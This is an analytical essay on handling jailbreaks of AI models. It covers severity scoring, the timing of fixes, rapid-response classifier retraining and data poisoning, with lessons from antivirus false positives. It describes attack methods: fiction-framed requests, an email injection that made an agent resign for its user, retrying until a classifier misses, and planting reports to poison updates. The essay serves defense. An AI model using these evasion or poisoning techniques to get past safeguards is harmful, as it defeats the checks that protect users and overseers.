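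If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however famous or easy it is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which staff may raise but not lower. Anthropic says they might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has produced one especially dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if no fix is in sight or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others that are still open.

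The ban on lowering the severity rating is sensible because a lab has commercial reasons to call a jailbreak minor. But it protects less than it appears to, because the same staff choose the four scores.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

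A useful example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool could find it then. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner can now find the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5 did in the June jailbreak. That account is disputed, but if it is correct, that jailbreak would also rate at or near zero.

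A jailbreak's severity rating can rise or fall over time. A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. A team that has set a relaxed deadline for a secret jailbreak should watch for a leak and shorten the deadline if one happens.

Unlike CISA's table, the draft sets no deadlines in days, so a researcher who reports a CJS-2 jailbreak has no date to hold Anthropic to. The company has made one promise about timing, which is to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity" for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, which matters because the promise only takes effect once staff have confirmed the severity.

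### Where the scale falls short

In response to the outline Anthropic published on June 30, Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The objection is right about agents but matters less for the jailbreaks the scale is meant to rate. If someone tricks Fable 5 into writing an exploit, the harm falls on whoever they attack, and it hardly matters which app they used.

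For agent exploits, the agent's access matters most, and the draft would handle them badly. The email that made an agent resign on its user's behalf gave nobody a new hacking ability, so its capability gain would be zero and scoring would stop at CJS-0. CISA's four questions would suit such attacks better with only small changes. The adapted questions would be whether anyone is using the attack, whether the agent reads text from strangers, whether an attacker can send such text in bulk, and how much the agent can do without asking.

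A worse gap is that none of the four axes covers whether attackers are using the jailbreak now. Anthropic's example of an emergency includes active use, but the scoring doesn't. The same omission was a main reason CISA moved away from CVSS. It should be easier to fix for jailbreaks, because a lab can search the requests on its own servers, while a software company often can't see who is attacking its customers.

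Scoring systems also differ in how they treat a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a rival score from 0 to 10, in which the share of vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, the range of subjects for 30% and the danger of the outputs for 30%. A jailbreak with the worst possible outputs on every subject would score about 6.5 if it worked on only one of 31 models across five vendors, and 10 if it worked on all 31. By contrast, Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak a lower score if attackers can get the same help from other widely available models.

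Both approaches are defensible. 0DIN ranks problems for the whole industry, while a single lab wants to know how much harm its own fix would prevent, which may be little if attackers can switch to a competitor. But if every lab gives a fix low priority for that reason, a jailbreak like Inception could stay unfixed on all eight services.

Resilient Cyber would also prefer that someone other than the labs own the scale. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author and a representative of Anthropic are both founding members of the scoring project. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft.

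### The arithmetic of delay

Once staff have rated a jailbreak's severity, they can roughly estimate how much harm each hour of delay would allow. To set a deadline, they also need to estimate how much harm a faulty update would cause and how quickly testing reduces the chance of one.

Let *a* be the harm the attack does per hour until the fix goes out, and *D* the damage from a faulty update. Without testing, the update is faulty with probability *p0*. Suppose that after *t* hours of testing the probability falls to p0·exp(−kt), where a larger *k* means faster testing. The expected total cost is then:

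C(t) = a·t + D·p0·exp(−kt)

Another hour of testing costs *a* and reduces the expected damage by about k·p0·D·exp(−kt). Testing is worth continuing as long as it saves more than it costs, so the best time to stop is when the two are equal:

t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·D/a)

If this is negative, even the first hour of testing costs more than it saves, and the update should go out at once.

Suppose the attack does $500 of harm an hour, an untested update has a 20% chance of being faulty, and a faulty update does $1,000,000 of damage. With k = 0.1, each hour of testing removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. Then k·p0·D is $20,000, which is 40 times the hourly harm *a*. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.7, and dividing it by k gives a best testing time of about 37 hours.

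| Hours of testing | Harm from the attack | Expected damage from a faulty update | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 | $6,000 | $60,200 | $66,200 |
| 24 | $12,000 | $18,100 | $30,100 |
| 37 | $18,500 | $4,900 | $23,400 |
| 72 | $36,000 | $100 | $36,100 |
| 168 | $84,000 | almost nothing | $84,000 |

The numbers are invented, but some of the conclusions don't depend on them much. Releasing with no testing is by far the worst option here, and waiting a week is the next worst. Releasing at any time from 30 to 48 hours costs within 10% of the minimum, so the exact hour hardly matters. Rough estimates are also good enough, because doubling *a* shortens the best time by only seven hours. Faster testing helps more, since raising *k* to 0.2 cuts the best time to 22 hours and the total cost to about $13,500.

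A stopgap signature also helps. If it reduces the harm from $500 an hour to $100, the best testing time for the full fix rises to 53 hours, but the total cost falls to about $6,300. Anthropic's preliminary mitigations presumably serve this purpose. The signature can be faulty too, but it is easier to check than the full fix.

Now suppose the lab first releases the update to 1% of users, which limits the damage from a fault to $10,000. The first hour of testing would save about $200 and still cost $500, so the formula gives a negative number and the update should go to that 1% immediately.

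This is a good reason to start small, but the other 99% of users stay unprotected in the meantime. Releasing to 1% prevents at most about $5 of the $500 in hourly harm. If *a* shrinks to $5 along with the damage, the formula gives 37 hours again. Starting early is worthwhile only because the full release has to wait for the first stage, and because live traffic is itself a test. If watching that traffic triples the speed at which staff find faults, the other users get the update after about 16 hours and the total cost falls by half, but there is no benefit if staff find faults no faster than they would in the lab.

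A small first rollout stage does even less against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. Giving the update to 1% of users prevents about 1% of the harm from injected instructions, but someone with a jailbreak can switch to an account that doesn't have the update yet.

The formula also leaves out changes in harm over time. Harm from an attack is rarely constant. It can start low, as with a weapon project that takes weeks, or jump when someone publishes the jailbreak. Some faults will survive any amount of testing. They raise the expected cost without changing the best time to stop testing, so the way to limit their damage is a quick rollback, which lowers *D*. Some harms are also hard to put in dollars. A team that can't decide what a 1% greater chance of a biological attack is worth won't get that value from the formula, though using it may help the team identify which number it disagrees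 about.

### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea goes back to Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. They studied when a system administrator should install a patch. Installing it too soon risks a bug in the patch, and installing it too late risks a break-in. LWN's article *When should one apply security patches?* explains their answer as the point where the expected cost of a bad patch, which falls over time, crosses the expected cost of a break-in, which rises. Their data pointed to 10 and 30 days after a patch's release as good times to install it.

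In the example above, the two costs are equal after about 27 hours, when they total around $27,000, but the total is lowest at 37 hours, at $23,400. The difference is small enough that most teams could use either point to set the deadline.

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the study, later summarized its data in *Microsoft and Security*, a post to a security mailing list. He wrote that about one patch in six was eventually replaced, usually within about 30 days. He added that administrators remember the bad patches and forget the good ones, so their impressions are a poor guide to how risky patches are.

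The administrators in Beattie and colleagues' study could wait while other people installed the patch and discovered its faults. Waiting works for one company but not if everyone does it. An AI lab can't rely on others in this way, because nobody discovers the faults in a classifier that sits unused on its servers. The lab has to find them itself, through testing or a staged release.

### How soon attackers arrive

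Ten days is now too long to leave many software flaws unpatched. Heaton cites an estimate from the security firm Checkmarx that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days in 2026. The firm's researchers expect it to be one minute by 2028. CISA (2026) warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. When attackers do exploit a flaw, they often do so before a company that patches monthly has fixed it. But the median includes only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited, so it doesn't show that every flaw needs a fix within two days.

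Labs have two advantages over software companies. Attackers can still probe a new classifier on the lab's own servers, but they learn much less from it than from a software patch, which they can study to find the flaw. The lab also doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything, which causes much of the 43-day median delay for software. But a jailbreak can spread as fast as people can copy a prompt, and anyone who has it can use it immediately. If a lab first learns of a jailbreak from a public post, it should assume that attackers have it too.

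### Deadlines for reporting

CISA's deadlines bind federal agencies, not AI labs. Labs do face legal deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but they can meet those without fixing the problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" on the payments news site The Paypers (November 2026).

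A working jailbreak usually isn't a reportable incident by itself. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. When a jailbreak contributes to such an incident, the report can easily be due before the repair is finished. A lab that needs ten days to retrain a classifier would have to file its New York report a week before the fix is ready, while the attack still works, so the lab and the state would both have to keep the details confidential.

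## Building the fix from a handful of observed attacks

The deadline limits which fixes a lab can use. In three days staff can write a rule or perhaps retrain a classifier, but they can't train a new version of the model. The fixes also differ in how easily staff can undo them and how many variants of an attack they stop.

### Choosing the kind of fix

Against the jailbreak that gets burglary instructions by asking for a scene in a novel, a lab has at least six options.

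| Fix | Speed | What it stops | Undoing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | Minutes to write | The reported prompt and near copies | Easy: delete the rule |
| New standing instructions (the system prompt) | Minutes to write | Some variants, but it is hard to predict which | Easy: restore the old text |
| Retrained classifier | About 1 to 10 days | The reported prompt and many variants | Easy if the lab kept the old version |
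| Retrained model | Weeks or more | Potentially most uses of the trick | Hard: the new version differs in other ways too |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Minutes, if a classifier already picks out the topic | Attacks that need the stronger model's abilities | Easy: change the routing |
| Switching a feature off | Minutes | Every attack that needs the feature | Easy, but users lose the feature until then |

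Anyone can read a fixed rule and see what it blocks, but a user can get around it by asking for a stage play. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks, concludes that trained classifiers generalize better to new techniques than rules do. Falling back to a weaker model wouldn't help here, because that model can also explain how to force a lock. Fallback makes more sense for tasks such as finding unknown flaws in software, where the weaker model is much less capable. Switching a feature off suits agents better than chatbots, since a lab can hardly stop a chatbot from writing fiction.

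Labs can combine these fixes. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection against the Atlas browser agent, the company released a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI also uses records of such attacks to improve its monitoring and safety instructions.

Some newer methods try to match the breadth of retraining in less time. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a short learned prefix that is added to everything a model reads. For the open model LLaMA-2, the prefix increases the parameter count by only 0.003%. It steers the model toward the behavior of a safer one, so the vendor needs a safer model to use as the target. The method could suit a company whose next model is safer but not ready to release.

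Another approach uses a classifier that reads a written policy along with each request, so staff can change what it blocks by editing the text. OpenAI offers one called gpt-oss-safeguard and recommends it for harms that change quickly or for which a developer has few examples. The company's internal version lets it change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. But reading a policy takes time and computing power on every request, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

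Ordinary classifiers don't adapt to new rules as easily. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes adding a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, the share of violations that two classifiers caught was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule, which they hadn't trained on, than for the rules they had trained on. An add-on method reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

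Written policies work best when the product has a narrow purpose. A ride-booking assistant, for example, can refuse every medical question, but a general chatbot can't. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks each request against lists of what an assistant should and shouldn't do. In the paper's test, the system approved 4.7% of the requests it should have blocked, compared with 25% for a generic check by a language model.

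A policy based on a few reports can easily become too broad. For example, after two complaints that an agent gave a client's insurance details to a coworker, a careless rule might stop coworkers from sharing anything. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) presents a system from Google that adds narrower rules where reports about similar cases conflict, and ignores a broad rule until enough evidence supports it. The system measures confidence in a rule with *s* confirmations and *c* contradictions by taking a low quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c), which gives a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. With no contradictions, the 5% quantile is about 0.22 after one confirmation and 0.87 after 20.

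### Rapid response

The term *rapid response* comes from *Rapid Response*, a November 2024 paper by Peng, Michael and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They observed that attackers had publicly broken even the best defenses within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole family of similar attacks after seeing one or a few examples, rather than trying to build a defense that nobody could beat.

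The key step is proliferation, in which a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else. From the burglary scene, it might write a scene about forging a passport and another about stealing a car. A classifier trained only on the original might learn to block any prompt about burglary or any prompt about a novel. It learns to recognize the shared strategy from the variants, and learns what to allow from harmless prompts in the training data.

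To test this, Peng and colleagues compared five ways to update a defense, using six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open models. They gave each defense a few successful attacks as examples, generated 1,000 variants per strategy, and measured how often new attacks succeeded. Some of the new attacks used the same version of the strategy as the examples, and others used an altered version that the examples didn't include.

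| Method | How it uses the examples | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match the attacks | Cut success more than 15-fold on seen versions, but did much worse on altered ones |
| Retrained classifier | It trains on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts | Best on both: more than 240-fold on seen versions and 15-fold on altered ones |
| Simple classifier on embeddings | It trains on a numerical summary of each prompt | Lost much of its effect on altered versions |
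| Examples shown to the classifier | Each request arrives with the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on altered versions than the text patterns did |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a safety reminder to append to the user's prompt | Gained little from additional variants |

The 240-fold and 15-fold cuts come from using a single example of each attack strategy. If an attack had worked 60% of the time, a 240-fold cut would reduce that to 0.25%, and a 15-fold cut to 4%. So a modest change to an attack made it about 16 times more likely to succeed than the version used to build the defense, though still far less likely than before the update.

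Proliferation, or generating variants of the observed attacks, accounted for much of the improvement. When the classifier was retrained on only the observed examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over seen and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger language model to write the variants helped less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest. A lab in a hurry should therefore generate many variants with whatever model it has.

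All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable and found it smallest for the retrained classifier. But they measured it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that also supplied the harmless prompts for training, and they acknowledge that using the same source probably helped the classifier. They had also filtered inappropriate content out of WildChat, which presumably removed many of the borderline requests that a new classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

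Some of the variants weren't faithful to the originals. In one case the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking how to build a bomb, but it wrote a question about how to build a device that warns neighbors of an emergency. A classifier trained on this as an attack may learn to block a reasonable question. Staff who can't read thousands of variants could at least read a sample.

### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

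A classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods, even if nobody reports a specific failure. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained it every week without new human labels. The classifier labeled each week's prompts as harmful or harmless and trained on those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of attacks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels.

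A classifier can learn from its own answers when attacks change gradually. If it still recognizes a slightly altered jailbreak this week, training on that prompt helps it recognize next week's version, which may have changed a bit more. If it misses the altered jailbreak, it trains on that prompt as harmless and may get worse.

The method therefore needs enough correct labels at the start and frequent retraining. When Piet and colleagues gave the classifier only a week of correct labels and retrained it monthly, it caught 95.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a classifier they never retrained.

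Attacks probably change more abruptly than these results suggest. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random, weighted by popularity, from only 76 prompts on a website and combined with different harmful requests. Much of the change over time was in which known prompts people preferred, so the classifier often received a jailbreak it had already seen. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around this particular classifier.

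A separate test used unfamiliar attacks from two automated methods that didn't appear in the data. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, the self-trained classifier caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. A second system, which judges a prompt by its effect instead of its wording, caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that produced a harmful answer, separates the trick from the request, and tries the trick with ten other harmful requests. If the model answers enough of them, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. This process is too slow to run on every request, but it could give staff the first example they need for a rapid response.

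### Making updates in a day

A security company has run a similar process on real customers' traffic. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese firm Sangfor has updated its safety classifier since April 2026. One round has four steps:

1. **Confirmation.** Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing a description with at least 30 examples.
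2. **Generation.** Language models take about five hours to write some 4,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless.
3. **Selection.** Over about three hours, the system checks the labels and runs the current classifier on each prompt eight times. It keeps every prompt that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
4. **Training.** The system trains a new classifier, which takes about six hours.

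The total is 16 hours, or 24 when the new classifier needs an extra round of correction. The same job took staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly, and staff took over.

The 16 hours don't include the time it takes to notice a threat and collect 30 examples, or the release review at the end. Ming and colleagues say these steps now determine how long an update takes. Sangfor could speed up confirmation too, but deliberately keeps people involved in it, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples.

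*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automates the collection of attacks as well. The system searches the web for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, and stores the prompts and summaries of the strategies. It compares each incoming request with this material and checks the model's answer separately. If the second check catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection.

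Starting with an empty collection, the first check went from catching 3% of attacks to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. With a full collection, the whole system caught 93.9% of attacks on one model, compared with 72% for Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta. It did best on attacks that reuse a fixed template. On two types that a language model rewrites for each attempt, it caught between 70% and 91%, depending on the type and the model under attack.

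GuardrailAgent is also slow and expensive. Its two checks take about ten seconds and cost $0.009 per request. The hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day would pay about $90,000 a day, since nearly all its requests are harmless and go through both checks. Such a system makes more sense in the background, collecting examples the lab can use to train a cheaper classifier.

### Whether updates erase what the classifier knew

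A classifier trained on new attacks can lose its ability to recognize old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This would be a serious problem for rapid response, because old jailbreaks remain online and attackers can reuse them.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested a small classifier designed for a toll road company's virtual assistant. It looks for prompts unlike its training data, treats them as possible jailbreaks, and trains on them one at a time. Across ten types of attack, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance, although the hardest type took 38. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. (F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught and the share of blocks that are correct.)

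This result came from training a small add-on and leaving the original classifier unchanged. Retraining the whole classifier taught it the new attacks just as well, but its score on ordinary prompts was only 80%.

However, this is weak evidence about whether an updated classifier still catches old jailbreaks. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues started again from the original classifier for each type of attack. They also trained one classifier on all ten types in sequence, and it caught every attack in the test. But they describe testing it on each type after it had learned that type, which doesn't show whether it still recognized the first type after learning the tenth.

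Sangfor's results are more informative because Ming and colleagues tested every version on all the earlier threats. The classifier's F1 score on the first threat was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth. On five of six general safety tests, it scored slightly higher than at the start, and on the other it scored 0.2 points lower.

Sangfor retrains the whole classifier each time, the method that worked worse for Yang and colleagues. This probably works for Sangfor because it trains on the examples from every earlier round, while Yang and colleagues trained only on the new attacks. Keeping old examples seems to matter more than how much of the classifier a lab retrains. It also makes a bad update easier to undo. Sangfor starts from the same base model each time, so staff can remove a faulty batch of examples and retrain.

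Its release rule is less reassuring. A new version can be released if it scores at least 95 on the latest threat and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points since the previous version, so a score could drop from 96 to 76 over four rounds without blocking a release. This hasn't happened, but a lab that copied the system should also compare each new score with the best earlier score on the same threat.

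Very frequent updates also risk overcorrection. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) presents a defense that can update after every request. Someone refining a jailbreak sends many similar prompts, which can push such a defense too far in one direction. To counter this, the defense weakens repeated updates in the same direction and mixes in older harmful and harmless prompts.

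### Whether updates block too much

An update can also reduce false positives if the lab includes the right harmless examples. Before Sangfor trained its classifier on role-play, the classifier caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts in the test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught slightly more of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

The harmless examples need to resemble the attacks. For an update about gambling, Sangfor's system pairs requests for help gambling with requests that discourage it. If the harmless half consisted of recipes and travel questions, the classifier could get nearly every training example right by blocking anything that mentions gambling. Examples that were easy for the old classifier matter too. When Ming and colleagues kept only the hard ones, the new classifier blocked 8.8% of harmless gambling prompts,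 compared with 1.5% for their usual mix.

Yang and colleagues' updates contained only jailbreaks, many of them in unusual formats. Their classifier may have learned to treat any unusual format as an attack. Testing it on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal this, but testing it on harmless prompts that contain encoded text, such as a programmer might paste in, could.

GuardrailAgent wrongly blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. On the hypothetical service, those rates would mean 160,000 and 10,000 wrongful blocks a day. Llama Guard's figure is based on a single blocked prompt, so its true rate could easily be several times higher, but the gap would still be large. Chang and colleagues point out that most of the blocked prompts would not have led to unsafe answers from modern models, but that does not help the users whose prompts are blocked.

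### Can fast fixes replace a robust defense?

Peng and colleagues presented rapid response as an alternative to making a defense robust in advance. They said it would work best if the lab notices attacks early, updates quickly, and is guarding against harms that take more than one answer to cause. The later studies show that labs can update quickly, but it is much less clear whether they can notice attacks early.

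Sangfor faced 15 new threats in about two months, or one every four days. The average number of open threats, meaning those without a fix, equals their arrival rate multiplied by how long each stays open. If staff start at once, an average of about 0.2 threats are open when a fix takes 20 hours, and 0.7 when it takes 65 hours by hand. If each threat first goes unnoticed for ten days, those averages rise to 2.7 and 3.2, so the faster fix reduces exposure by only about 15%.

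The calculation leaves out one big advantage of automation. Sangfor's staff could handle at most three or four threats a month by hand, while seven or eight were arriving, so the backlog would have kept growing.

Existing defenses tend to do worst on the attacks that are hardest to notice. AdaptiveGuard updates when it detects prompts that look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on false claims about territory written in ordinary language, it never triggered an update, and its F1 score was only 19. *Lattice* (2026) uses a general safety classifier to find conversations that its more specific rules missed. It found eight gaps in one test, and five updates raised its F1 score from 86% to 93%. But Ming and colleagues point out that it can't find an attack that the general classifier also misses.

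Labs can look for attacks themselves instead of waiting to observe them. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the company was investing in automated attacks on its own products and in "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Fortune, 2025). The automated attacks matter especially for agents, where one successful attack by email can do all the damage. A lab that finds the attack first can defend against it before it has any victims.

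There is little evidence on how these defenses hold up against attackers who adapt. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was searching the updated classifier for gaps. They warn that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it. Sangfor's customers presumably include people who change their prompts when they get blocked, but Ming and colleagues don't measure how quickly those people get past each update.

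Chang and colleagues tested adaptive attackers on a small scale. They had a language model reword jailbreaks until the prompts no longer resembled the stored examples. More of the reworded prompts got past the comparison with those examples, but the check against known strategies caught enough of them that overall detection improved slightly. They also added instructions to the prompts to manipulate the system, but this didn't work reliably. These results are encouraging, but the attacker in the rewording test only swapped synonyms to defeat one of the two checks. A person trying to defeat both would probably do better.

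An attacker can sometimes get past an updated defense just by trying repeatedly. If 1.3% of attempts still succeed after an update, as with the best method in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 53 times has an even chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts with similar wording tend to fail together, so the attacker may need more. The lab can also notice the failures and suspend an account after ten blocked attempts, and the chance of succeeding within ten attempts is only about 12%. Suspensions make it harder to find a way past the new classifier by trial and error, unless the attacker can keep opening new accounts or practice on another company's model.

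## Keeping planted data out of the update

An attacker who can't get past a classifier may try to influence its next update instead, since strangers supply some of the data used for that update. Fast updates make this easier, because a fully automated system may release a rule before a person has read any of the samples.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. They showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. A more focused attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. A company could use it, for example, to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer.

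Antivirus companies automated their updates because new malicious files appeared in huge numbers and each one circulated only briefly. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe the system they worked on at Microsoft. It collected suspicious files from customers and other security companies, analyzed them, looked up what other vendors had concluded, and generated signatures. Microsoft had prepared for attackers who might overload this system or break into it, but was less prepared for attackers who sent it misleading files.

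### Microsoft's false detections of March 2013

On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began identifying three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service, and a utility called File Scout. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours. Batchelder later told Reuters that he took roughly six hours to find the cause, so diagnosis probably accounted for most of the delay.

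The day before, someone had fed Microsoft's system hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to detect malware. The system misclassified the files as disguised malware and created signatures for them. The signatures were broad so that they would catch related files too, and they matched the clean code that a doctored file shared with the genuine program. At least one partner company copied a signature and made the same mistake.

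The first wave lasted until April 12 and included about 300 files. A second wave began on April 29 and had reached about 2,000 files by October, when it was still going. These were junk files that nobody used, and some were built to match the same signature as an unrelated program. One nearly caused another false detection. The sender used Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, to submit the files to VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus scanners and shares them with security companies.

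Batchelder and Jia thought the attacker was still learning how the system worked, and that the next step might be to make it block a chosen company's software. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Microsoft then made several changes:

| Weakness | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Files arrived through other companies with no reliable account of their origin | Companies that share samples must attest to where they got them |
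| A detection by another vendor counted as evidence | The system stopped giving credit for such detections |
| Crafted clean files led to broad signatures | The system looks for such files and signs them only with signatures for the exact file |
| The exact signatures relied on a checksum that a different file could match | A file must also match a much stronger fingerprint (SHA-1) |
| Attackers could fake reports from customers' machines | Microsoft monitors those reports for anomalies |

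The third change would also suit AI labs. A signature for one exact file does little harm if the file turns out to be clean. A lab could similarly create a signature for a reported prompt before vetting the report, but train a classifier on the report only after vetting it.

### How false detections spread between companies

Microsoft had to stop giving credit for other vendors' detections because antivirus companies had been copying each other for years. Many magazines ranked products by running them on hundreds of thousands of files, far too many to check by hand. Testers often counted a file as malicious if several scanners flagged it, so a company could lose points for correctly leaving a clean file alone, and it was safer to copy its rivals' mistakes.

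The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky demonstrated this in 2010 and described the test in its own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies detected the ten falsely labeled files. Kaspersky acknowledged that overly sensitive scanners probably explained some of this. The account gives no figures for the ten unlabeled files, and those figures would have helped separate copying from ordinary mistakes.

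The rival company ESET thought the demonstration exaggerated the problem. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), on ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, pointed out that several vendors had detected only one or two of the files. But the companies agreed on the main lesson, and researchers from both wrote in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that VirusTotal was never meant for validating samples.

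A false detection can also spread when the company that made the file never labels it as malicious. Boris Sharov, who ran the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company sent a testing lab two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them immediately, and a week later about half of all products did.

These experiments used files that nobody needed, but the attacks that followed used popular software. Over several months in 2012, Kaspersky received dozens of copies of genuine programs with malicious code added. Its system correctly classified the copies as malicious. In November, the makers of the genuine programs released new versions, and Kaspersky's products blocked them because they resembled the doctored copies. The blocked programs included Steam, a gaming platform, and QQ, a Chinese messaging program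 (Kaspersky, 2015, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*). A test on the software available when the detections were added could have missed the fault, because the new versions didn't exist yet. Companies therefore have to repeat such tests after releasing an update.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of sabotaging its rivals. They said that the company had doctored files for more than ten years to make competitors' products block clean software, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that copied its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign, and Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations complete nonsense. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab said they might not be genuine and repeated the denial.

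The allegation remains unproven. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and Kaspersky was itself a victim of similar attacks. The 2010 experiment shows that the company knew about the weakness, but by then so did everyone else in the industry. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, which was probably right because the attacks required the same fixes whoever was behind them. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies trusted each other's verdicts less readily.

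### What planted data does to AI defenses

*Rapid Poison*, the June 2026 study of rapid response, found that planting about 1% of a classifier's training data could cause either kind of error. In some tests, the updated classifier blocked every harmless request of a kind the attacker had chosen. In others, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a phrase the attacker had picked. An attacker needed only 18 planted reports to reach 1%, because proliferation turned each one into three or four training samples.

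The damage can be narrow enough to escape notice. When the attack targeted one academic subject, the classifier blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on that subject, but only about 5% of those on other subjects. Ordinary triage wouldn't have stopped the planted reports. An automated check of whether a report was harmful passed 97% of them, compared with 90% of genuine ones. A planted report can contain a jailbreak that works, so reproducing the jailbreak doesn't show that the report is safe to learn from.

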